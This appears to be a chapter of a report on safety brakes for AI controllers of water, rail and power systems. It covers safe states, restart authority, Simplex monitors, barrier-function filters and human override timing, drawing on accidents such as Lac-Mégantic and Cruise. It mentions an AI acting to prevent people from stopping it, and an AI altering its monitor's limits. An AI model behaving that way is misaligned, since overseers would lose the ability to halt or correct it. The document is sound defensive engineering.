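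A train that stops in a tunnel during a fire may trap its passengers. Perez explains that on current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out.

A stopped train can still be dangerous if nobody talks to the passengers. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. In 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that had stopped partly inside the tunnel at Clapham Common.

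A stopped train is an obstacle to the next one. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Crews later clipped a wire across both rails to set the signals behind the train to danger. A safety brake on an AI train driver would also have to alert the signalling system.

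For a driverless car, the choice is usually between stopping in the lane and pulling over. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the name overstates how safe this state is, because the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and another available condition might be safer.

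### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. It does not cover trains or cars, so the last example in the table is an analogy.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut immediately | The pressure switch at the pumping station cuts the motor |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power is cut | A variable-speed drive slows the pump over 30 seconds, then disconnects it |
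| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | A driverless car stands still with its brakes, cameras and radio link working |

A category 0 stop works even if the electronics needed for a gentler stop have failed. But stopping a pump abruptly can send a pressure surge along the main, so a designer might use category 1 for most trips and keep category 0 for when the pressure keeps rising.

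The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 has two weaknesses because it leaves the power on. The power may fail, which led to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, or the control system may use it to move the machine again, which resembles what happened in the Cruise crash.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: valves that closed when power failed

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without a pump. In each one, steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of cold water, condensed, and ran back by gravity. The condensers could work without electricity as long as their valves were open.

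The pipes carried radioactive steam, so the designers wanted the valves to close if a pipe broke. Because the detection circuit could not detect a break without power, they designed the logic to command the valves to close if control power was lost. This design was fail-safe against a leak, but when the tsunami knocked out the DC supply that powered the controls, the same logic began to shut off the reactor's cooling.

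Electric motors moved the valves, so how far each one closed depended on which power supply failed first. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work after that. According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO found that one loop's tank had lost water without leaking, and concluded that two of the valves on that loop had not shut fully. The tank was 65% full in October, compared with a normal level of 80%. The two accounts are compatible, since a nearly closed valve can let a little steam through.

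The condenser stopped partly because operators had closed one of its valves. Before the tsunami, they had been opening and closing it by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it happened to be closed when the power failed. The fail-safe logic then closed other valves that should have stayed open, and the control room had no working indicator lights to show that they had closed.

When some DC power returned, the lamps showed that two valves were closed. Operators opened them at 6:18 pm, nearly three hours after the flood, and saw steam. Seven minutes later they closed one of them again, fearing that the tank was running out of water.

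These valves needed to be closed if a pipe broke and open if the reactor had no other cooling, but a valve can have only one default position. A designer who calls a valve "fail-safe" should specify which danger it is safe against. At the pumping station, an outlet valve that closes when it loses the AI's signal would limit flooding from a burst main, but it would also cut off a hospital's water every time the network failed.

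### Lac-Mégantic: a parked train that needed a running engine

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train carried 7.7 million litres of crude oil. He shut down four of the five locomotives and left the fifth running overnight.

The train had two air brake systems that responded to a loss of air in opposite ways. The automatic brakes on every car were meant to come on when pressure dropped in a pipe along the train, which is a fail-safe design. The independent brakes, on the locomotives only, needed air pressure to stay on, and a compressor on the running locomotive supplied it. The engineer applied the independent brakes and seven hand brakes, then released the automatic brakes.

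The forces in the table come from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*.

| | Force (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Needed to hold the train on the slope | 146,700 |
| Hand brakes | 48,600 |
| Independent brakes at full pressure | 215,500 |
| Total when parked | 264,100 |
| Total when the train began to move | 146,000 |

The hand brakes provided only a third of the force needed. The engineer tested them with the independent brakes still on, so the train would have stayed put however weak the hand brakes were.

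That night the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The compressor stopped, and air leaked from the brakes at about 1 pound per square inch a minute. An hour later the train rolled away. It derailed in the middle of Lac-Mégantic at 65 mph, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

The automatic brakes could probably have held the train until morning, but they came on only if pressure fell by about 3 psi a minute. The leak was too slow to trigger them, and any rate-of-change limit can miss a slow change in the same way.

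Other defences also failed. A safety device should have applied the brakes when the breakers were switched off, but its wiring prevented this. Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer, who did not know the system in detail, had shut them down. The railway's minimum of nine hand brakes would not have held the train either, since the Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that 18 to 26 were needed with the automatic brakes released.

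It would have been hard to predict how long the air would last. When investigators shut down a similar train, the brake pressure took 1 hour 35 minutes to fall to the level at which the real train had moved. With the locomotives from the accident, the same drop took 1 hour 6 minutes in a later test and just under an hour on the night itself. A utility whose safe state depends on batteries or stored air should plan for someone to arrive well before the supply is expected to run out.

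The traffic controller knew that no locomotive was running, but assumed that the hand brakes were enough. A proper test would have been to release all the air brakes and check whether the train stayed still. Engineers should test a safe state on an AI-controlled plant the same way, by removing everything that might be missing in an emergency, including the AI and mains power.

After the accident, Canada's transport ministry focused on securing stopped trains. Perez reports that, among other measures, it ordered railways not to leave locomotives unattended on main track when they were coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods.

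### Cruise: a car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

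According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided after a collision whether the car should stay put or pull out of traffic, based on factors such as the point of impact, the other people or vehicles involved and the apparent severity. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over, which might have been reasonable after a scrape with another car.

Consultants hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman. He describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning the system worked as built but its design could not handle the situation.

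The choice of safe state depended on the car's perception at a moment when perception was especially hard. The woman was too close to the car for its lidar, a laser-based sensor, to detect her properly. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software, which never recognised that a person was there, responded to the slip by slowing to a stop.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath. He favours waiting briefly for remote staff. In the Cruise collision, they connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Cruise had a reason not to wait, since it had faced heavy criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

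On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a short wait is a minor problem compared with the risk of dragging someone. The wait would be harder to justify on a dark motorway, where another vehicle might hit the stationary car. Designers also need a rule for when the radio link fails, because a car that waits for permission could otherwise wait indefinitely.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean between one such collision every two years and about five a year. The estimate came from Cruise's own driving data and simulations, so it covers only the circumstances that Cruise thought to examine.

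### What to preserve at a stop

A brake must first preserve whatever the safe state depends on, such as cooling for a reactor, air for a train's brakes or pressure in a water main. It must also handle commands the AI has already sent. If the AI at the pumping station sent the local controller a day of set points before it was disconnected, the pump will keep following them until someone cancels them.

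None of the forty AI instruments in Perez's survey defines a safe state or the order in which to shut down a system's parts. The order matters because an AI agent can be halted in at least six places: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and stopping one may leave the others running. For example, if a utility's supplier turns off the model, the program on the utility's own server keeps running. Cutting that server's power stops the program but may corrupt the logs.

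A sensible order for the pumping station would be:

1. Block new commands from the AI to the equipment.
2. Cancel its queued commands and restore the default set points.
3. Check the tank level and pressure to confirm that the old controller is coping.
4. Copy the logs, the recent sensor readings and the exact version of the model.
5. Shut down the AI's program and its access to the model.

If a pipe is about to burst, the pressure switch should cut the motor without waiting for any of this.

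The fourth step matters because investigators may otherwise have nothing to examine. At Lac-Mégantic, the lead locomotive's event recorder kept logging brake pressure after the engine stopped, which let investigators reconstruct the leak minute by minute. Cruise had good sensor data too, but the first two videos its car sent to remote staff did not show the car dragging the woman. The company initially classed the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not establish that she had been dragged until more than six hours later.

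There is little law on what happens after an AI system is stopped. Perez found one partial rule in force. China's measures on human-like AI services require providers to store records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require the model and its operating data to be preserved when the government orders a stop, but it has not become law.

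### Who decides on restart

Under machinery standards, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. Someone has to give a separate start command, ideally after checking that nobody is in the way. The Cruise car could move again without such a command, because the same software that had just misread the collision also cleared the car to move.

Restarting too early can also bring the original fault back. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Press reports describe an earlier shutdown that June. If the malware caused that one too, the plant restarted with its safety system still compromised.

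Aviation has a more formal procedure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019 without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but required specific corrective actions on each aircraft and new pilot training before flights resumed. When the agency grounded the Boeing 787 over battery fires in 2013, it required a modified battery system before the model could return. Both models needed an approved fix before flying again, but the accident investigations did not have to be finished.

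In the Cruise case, the company and the regulators shared the decision to restart. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet and committed to installing the update before resuming. The company designed the remedy but needed the state's permission to use it in California.

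Staff on duty at a plant usually have to decide whether to stop it. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee reports in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* that shift supervisors at Fukushima Daiichi were responsible for decisions in an accident. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one. No AI instrument in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

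It makes sense to let more people stop an AI than restart it. If the old controller can run the pumping station, an unnecessary stop does little harm, while a premature restart could repeat whatever nearly burst the main. But the brake in the earlier example has 53 false trips a year, so a full investigation after every trip would be impractical. The utility could let an operator reconnect the AI once someone has fixed an obvious cause, such as a dirty sensor, and require an engineer's approval after any unexplained or repeated trip.

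It is hard to prove that retraining has fixed a learned controller. Engineers can replay the recorded readings and check that the model no longer gives the bad command, but retraining may have changed its response to other readings. A cautious utility would first let the AI propose commands without carrying them out, and compare them with what the old controller does. It would return control to the AI only after the comparison had covered periods of high and low demand and a few simulated faults.

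## Backup controllers that take over from the AI

When a safety brake disconnects the AI at the imaginary pumping station, the old controller takes over the plant in whatever condition the AI left it. If the tank is full and the inlet is wide open, no controller can prevent a flood. The brake therefore has to act while the backup can still keep the plant safe, and engineers can often calculate when that is.

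### The Simplex architecture

A common design for backup control is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller, here the AI, normally runs the plant but is too complex to verify fully. A simpler backup controller performs less well, but engineers have checked it thoroughly. A monitor selects which controller's commands reach the equipment. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as using simplicity to control complexity, and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among the earlier applications.

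Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the plant's condition one cycle later if the equipment carries out that command.
3. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that condition, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup.

The plant stays safe however bad the AI's commands are, as long as the backup could keep it safe at the start. After each control cycle, either the AI's command has left the plant in a state where the backup can still keep it safe, or the backup has already taken over.

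Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this argument uses no information about how the advanced controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the AI without redoing the proof. ("Run-time assurance" is a general term for mechanisms that check commands during operation and change the unsafe ones. Simplex is one kind.)

The proof covers only the limits that engineers wrote down. A monitor that guards only against overflow will not stop the AI from wasting electricity or adding too little chlorine.

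### How early the switch must come

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A plant is in an admissible state if it is within its limits. An admissible state is also recoverable if the backup could take over now and keep the plant within those limits from then on. A tank with water 20 cm below the brim and the inlet wide open is in an admissible state, but that state may not be recoverable.

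For example, an AI might control the inlet valve of a small tank at a water treatment works. At full inflow, the water rises 1 cm a second. The valve starts to close 30 seconds after the switch to the backup, then closes steadily over the next 60 seconds. In the worst case, no water leaves the tank during this time.

- Rise during the delay: 30 s × 1 cm/s = 30 cm
- Rise while the valve closes: 60 s × 0.5 cm/s on average = 30 cm
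- Total rise: 60 cm

The monitor must therefore switch when the water is at least 60 cm below overflow.

A partly open valve needs less room. Let *v* be the valve opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The water rises 30*v* cm during the delay and 30*v*² cm while the valve closes. The second term is squared because a smaller opening both lowers the flow and shortens the closing time. A half-open valve needs 22.5 cm. The recoverable region is every combination of water level and valve opening that leaves at least 30*v* + 30*v*² cm of room.

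Commands the AI has already sent can make this calculation wrong. Suppose the AI has just ordered the half-open valve to open fully, and the valve does so during the 30-second delay. The water then rises 22.5 cm during the delay and another 30 cm as the valve closes, for a total of 52.5 cm. A monitor that uses only the valve's present position would switch to the backup controller much too late.

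The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the recoverable region by an amount based on the plant's fastest rate of change and the length of a time step. If the monitor checks the tank every five seconds, it should switch to the backup controller at 65 cm.

Because of that margin, the AI can never fill the top fifth of a three-metre-deep tank at full speed. A valve that starts to close after 5 seconds and finishes 20 seconds later would reduce the margin to 20 cm, but closing a valve quickly can send a pressure surge through the pipe. How much freedom the AI gets therefore depends heavily on ordinary equipment such as valves.

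A tank with one valve is easy to analyse, but a power grid has thousands of changing quantities. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to find the recoverable region of a more complicated system:

- **Calculate it in advance.** The monitor then has little to do during operation. But the calculation can become intractable for a complex system, and it often gives a region much smaller than the true one, so the monitor removes the AI unnecessarily.
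- **Simulate the backup in every cycle.** The monitor checks whether the backup could bring the plant from its present condition to one that engineers already know is safe. This adapts more easily to changes in the plant, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

Several backup controllers can enlarge the range of states from which they can recover the plant, because one may succeed where another cannot. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses such designs and finds that the quality of the switching rule still depends on how well engineers have mapped the states each backup can recover the plant from.

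The 60 cm figure assumes that the valve is the tank's only inlet. If another AI controls a second inlet, the calculation also needs an upper limit on what that AI might do. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this by deriving each component's switching rule from explicit assumptions about its surroundings. The resulting guarantee holds only if neighbouring components meet those assumptions.

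### When control returns to the AI

Suppose the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the water is more than 65 cm below the brim. The AI opens the valve again, the water rises, and the monitor switches back to the backup controller. This rapid switching, which control engineers call chatter, could continue all day and wear out the valve.

One remedy is to set a different level for returning control to the AI, such as 100 cm below the brim. Another is to latch the switch, so that the backup stays in charge until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Latching suits the pumping station, where the old controller can run the plant for weeks, but is less suitable for an aircraft if the backup can fly only one emergency manoeuvre.

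*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a third remedy, blending the two controllers' commands and gradually adjusting their weights. This makes the handover smoother, but the blended command needs its own safety check. For example, if one controller steers a vehicle left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands would send it straight into the obstacle.

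### Correcting one command at a time

Removing the AI because of one bad command may be excessive. If the AI commands slightly too much inflow, a safety filter can reduce the inflow and leave the AI in control.

A filter for reinforcement learning is often called a shield. It can operate while the AI is still learning by trial and error, when the AI is most likely to try something dangerous. The usual alternative is to reduce the AI's reward when it does something unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these penalties are difficult to weight correctly and don't guarantee safety during operation.

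The Robotarium is a laboratory where outside users upload their own code to drive a group of small robots. The code is completely untrusted, and checking every program beforehand would take too long, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands as the code runs to prevent collisions.

The Robotarium's filter uses a control barrier function, a formula for how far the system is from danger. Suppose the state of the plant, *x*, changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The filter accepts a command only if

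∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The terms have these meanings:

- *h*(*x*) is the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- ∇*h*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) is the rate at which the margin changes by itself, whatever the command.
- ∇*h*(*x*)·*g*(*x*)*u* is the rate at which the command changes the margin.
- α(*h*(*x*)) is the fastest rate at which the margin may shrink. It is zero at the edge of the safe region and grows with the margin.

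The first two terms of the inequality add up to the margin's total rate of change. The inequality means that the AI may approach the limit but must slow down as it gets closer, and may not go past it.

For the tank, let *h* be the distance from the water to the brim in centimetres, and suppose for now that the valve responds instantly. Water leaves at a rate that lowers the level by 0.1 cm a second, and the inflow *u* raises it. If α(*h*) is 0.01*h*, the condition becomes

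0.1 − *u* + 0.01*h* ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ 0.1 + 0.01*h*.

Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the AI's original command. The table shows what happens if the AI keeps commanding an inflow of 0.9 cm a second.

| Distance to the brim | Highest inflow allowed (cm/s) | Inflow after filtering (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cm | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 cm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 cm | 0.2 | 0.2 |
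| 0 cm | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the brim, inflow equals outflow and the water stops rising. With these numbers, the filter first intervenes when the water is 80 cm below the brim. If α(*h*) were 0.05*h*, it would not intervene until 16 cm below the brim, and would then reduce the inflow much more sharply.

This margin would be wrong for the real valve, which takes a minute to close. Near the brim, the filter would require a sudden reduction that the valve could not deliver. The margin has to subtract the 30*v*² cm that the water will rise while the valve closes, plus an allowance for the delay. Finding a suitable margin is usually the hardest part of building such a filter, for the same reason that a recoverable region is hard to calculate.

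A predictive safety filter tests a whole plan instead of a rate of change. It takes the AI's next command and searches for later commands that would bring the plant to a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. If it finds such a plan, it lets the AI's command through. If not, it searches for the smallest change to the command that makes a safe plan possible.

Suppose the valve is fully open, the water is 70 cm below the brim, and the AI commands the valve to stay open for another five seconds. The water would rise 5 cm in that time and another 60 cm during any shutdown that followed. The total is 65 cm, so the filter allows the command. If the water were 62 cm below the brim, the same command would leave too little room, and the filter would have to start closing the valve. A filter can also store each successful plan and follow the last one if it fails to find a new plan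 in time.

Hobbs and colleagues compared two Simplex designs and two barrier-function filters in a simulation of a car accelerating towards a wall. All four kept the car within nearly the same safe region. The Simplex designs switched abruptly from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters changed the command gradually and were slightly more cautious. The simulation had one moving object, one limit and an exact model, so it illustrates the methods but gives little evidence of how they would perform in a water network.

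### Where the guarantees fail

Both Simplex and safety filters depend on a model of the plant. The tank example assumed that inflow falls in proportion as the valve closes, but some valves let through nearly the full flow until they are almost shut. If the flow stays at its maximum for the first 40 of the 60 seconds and then drops steadily to zero, the water rises 80 cm after the switch instead of 60. A monitor set to 65 cm would let the tank overflow.

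Engineers can measure how the valve behaves, but its behavior may change with age. A more cautious method is to design the filter to keep the plant safe across a range of conditions. If the outflow from the tank might stop, they should design for an outflow of zero instead of 0.1 cm a second. A wider range leaves the AI less freedom, but the filter gives no protection when the plant goes outside the range.

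Sometimes no command is safe. For example, a tank may have room for an inflow of only 0.2 cm a second when the channel that feeds it will flood a road unless the tank accepts 0.3. The filter's equations then have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready for such cases, but the backup faces the same two limits, so someone has to decide beforehand which limit may be broken. That decision is easy when an aircraft must either enter forbidden airspace or hit the ground. The choice between flooding a road and releasing partly treated water is harder, and a utility's managers should make it rather than leave it to the software.

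Both methods fail when a sensor is faulty, as do the model-based triggers described earlier. If the level sensor reads 40 cm too low, the tank overflows even though the backup closes the valve as intended.

Filters largely avoid chatter, but they can hide an AI's deterioration. If the AI commands a dangerous inflow every minute and the filter corrects it every time, the water level looks normal, and staff may learn of the problem only when the filter fails. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long a safety mechanism is in control and how much it changes the commands. A utility could use those measurements as another trigger for switching to the old controller when corrections become frequent.

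### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a Simplex-style brake, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in its F-16s since 2014. Its record shows that an automatic takeover can work in daily use, but not how well a backup would cope with an AI, because Auto GCAS guards against the errors of a human pilot.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies this manoeuvre and then gives control back to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system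 pulled it out of the dive.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the Air Force's magazine, reports that the laboratory's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would suggest a failure rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. But the test team chose the conditions, and real emergencies may happen in less favourable ones.

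The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported earlier that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raises the total to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time. In the Arizona case, the student's instructor learned only from the cockpit display recording whether the system or the student had levelled the aircraft.

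AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a design figure based on historical accidents. It estimates how many kinds of crash the system covers, not its success rate in operation. AFRL's totals leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of missed or false trips.

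The designers took false trips very seriously. They ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system's purpose comes last because pilots can switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers measured how much time was left before even the hardest pull-up would have scraped the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots, a small group that knew the system unusually well, and found that they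 trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms.

A utility could make a similar measurement from its AI's records. Suppose the AI at the treatment works normally starts to close the valve when the water is 85 cm below the brim, and the monitor must act at 65 cm. At full inflow, the water takes 20 seconds to rise from the first level to the second. If the AI normally waits until 66 cm, the gap is one second, and small sensor errors will cause false trips. The utility would then have to make the AI start closing the valve earlier or buy a faster valve.

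Auto GCAS has advantages that a brake on a power grid would lack. The ground does not move, engineers understand the aircraft's motion well, and one manoeuvre deals with nearly every case. The system also does not activate in some situations where a sudden pull-up would be dangerous, such as landing and aerial refuelling.

Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre, but this reduces the protection. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that an aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrides the autopilot for 0.3 seconds.

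### Google's cooling controller

In August 2018, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described an AI that directly controlled the cooling in Google's data centres. An earlier version had recommended settings, which operators entered themselves.

The AI ran on remote servers and received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI chose the one that would save the most energy within a set of safety limits. It discarded any action it had low confidence in. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

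Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the system could also exit automatically. In either case, the conventional rules that had previously run the cooling took over. This resembles Simplex, but it uses a local check instead of fully calculating what the backup could recover from.

Of the two checks, only the local one is independent of the models that choose the AI's actions, because those models also produce the AI's confidence estimates. Google also kept the AI within narrower operating limits than the equipment could tolerate, which reduced the savings but left more room for the system to recover under the old rules.

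DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% within months. It did not report how often the local system rejected an instruction, how often the backup took over, or whether the temperature ever went outside its limits during a handover. The case shows that an AI can control large cooling equipment with a conventional backup in place, but gives no failure rate for the backup.

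Data centres are also an easier test than public water supplies. The company that built the AI owned the buildings and employed the operators. It could also move computing work elsewhere if a site overheated, whereas it is harder to move a town's demand for water to another pumping station.

### Keeping the brake separate from the AI

Simplex protects the system only if the monitor and the backup keep working when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three programs run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the monitor and the backup stop along with the AI. *S3A* describes a version with the monitor and backup on a separate chip. This removes one shared cause of failure, but the two chips may still depend on the same sensors and power supply.

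**Sensors.** The monitor at the treatment works needs its own level sensor, preferably of a different type from the AI's. A float switch near the top of the tank would not share the faults of an ultrasonic sensor. The backup controller also needs a reliable level reading, since with a false one it may overfill the tank just as the AI did.

Auto GCAS depends on shared equipment in this way. A Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the air force had fitted the system to its fleet. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He explained that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

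Auto GCAS is designed to stay inactive when a supporting system fails. That makes sense in an aircraft, where the pilot is usually conscious and a pull-up based on false data could cause a crash. A brake on an AI controller should usually switch to the old controller when its monitor loses a sensor, because the monitor can't check whether the AI is safe without it. Switching has little downside as long as the old controller still has good readings.

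If the AI and the monitor share a power supply, one failure can stop both and leave the valve open. A fail-safe switch disconnects the AI automatically if the monitor loses power. The backup controller needs its own power supply, and so does the valve, because a working controller cannot close a valve whose motor has no power.

**Write access.** The AI should have no way to change the monitor's limits, the monitor's model of the plant, or the backup's program and default set points. Every command from the AI to the valve must also pass through the switch. An old maintenance connection that bypasses the switch would let the AI keep controlling the valve after the monitor had switched control to the backup.

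The people who maintain the system can accidentally undo the separation between the AI and the monitor. If a supplier updates both in one package, a single mistake can affect them both. The supplier should update them separately, and the utility should test the monitor before reconnecting the AI.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international AI safety conference, lists the transfer of critical tasks to another system as one difficulty of shutting down an AI. It also warns that an AI might act to prevent people from stopping it. Separate write access helps protect against both this and ordinary faults.

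Separation is costly, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding run-time assurance where a simple controller could meet the requirements alone. The old controller at the pumping station already keeps the town supplied. If the AI saves only a little electricity, the utility may do better to keep using the old controller alone than to pay for a second set of sensors, a monitor and the staff to maintain them.

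## Human operators: when they can override and when they cannot

A Simplex design can switch from the AI to the old controller automatically. Operators are needed when the monitor misses a danger or trips unnecessarily, and to decide whether the AI can resume control of the plant. The laws described earlier rely on people even more, since most of them require a person who can stop the system.

That person can have four different jobs. At the imaginary pumping station:

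- An approver reads each pumping schedule the AI proposes, and the pump does nothing new until she accepts it.
- A supervisor watches the AI run the pump and can disconnect it.
- A restart authority decides when a disconnected AI may control the pump again.
- An overruler cancels the brake itself, for example by restarting the motor after the pressure switch has cut it.

One operator may do all four jobs on a single shift, but the jobs fail in different ways. An approver who falls asleep stops new commands from reaching the pump, while a supervisor who falls asleep leaves the AI running unwatched. Overruling is the riskiest job because the operator assumes the brake is wrong and could be mistaken.

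### How much time a person has

A person can prevent harm only if the time they take to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, plus the time the equipment takes to respond, is less than the time available. The figures below are illustrative.

On a power line, relays and circuit breakers typically clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. A person waiting with a finger on a button takes about twice that long to press it after a light comes on, and training cannot close that gap. Other problems develop more slowly. A moderately overloaded line may take many minutes to heat up dangerously, giving an operator time to approve a plan to reroute the power. Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar distinction, leaving the prevention of cascading electrical failures to automatic systems but requiring a person's approval to restore service.

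Now take a train under an AI driver, travelling at 40 metres a second (144 km/h) with a fallen tree 1,000 metres ahead. Emergency braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 800 metres. That leaves 200 metres, or five seconds, for a person to notice the tree and apply the brakes. A driver looking out of the cab might manage it. A supervisor in a control room who takes ten seconds uses up 400 metres, and the train hits the tree at 72 km/h. (Remote staff who look after many vehicles at once have a further problem, which comes up in the next section.)

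Operators usually have far more time to respond to water quality problems. For example, if the AI at a treatment works cuts the chlorine dose too far and the water takes six hours to reach the first house, operators have up to six hours to intervene before anyone receives it.

- Notice: an analyser raises an alarm after 10 minutes.
- Understand: the operator spends 30 minutes taking and testing a second sample.
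- Decide: she spends 15 minutes consulting a manager.
- Act: switching to the old controller takes 5 minutes.
- Equipment response: the dose takes 10 minutes to recover.

The total is 70 minutes, which leaves the utility nearly five of the six hours to hold back the badly treated water. But if its only check is a laboratory test that takes a day, it won't notice the problem until long after the six hours have passed, so a better sensor would help more than a faster operator.

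| Job | Short circuit on a power line | Tree ahead of a train | Too little chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | Too slow | Feasible for departures, too slow for braking | Feasible |
| Supervising with a power to stop | Too slow | Feasible from the cab, doubtful from a control room | Feasible |
| Ordering a restart | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| Overruling the brake | Only after the breaker has opened | Only seconds to judge | Feasible |

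Restarts are feasible in every column because there is usually no hurry to restart a safely stopped process. The table's entries depend on the operator paying attention and interpreting the readings correctly, and neither can be safely assumed.

### People check less when the automation is usually right

Psychologists call the loss of attention to an automated system "automation complacency". Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and step in whenever an automated system missed an engine fault. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability alternated between good and poor. Volunteers who only monitored the system did well in both conditions, so the missed failures came from having other work, which control room operators nearly always have.

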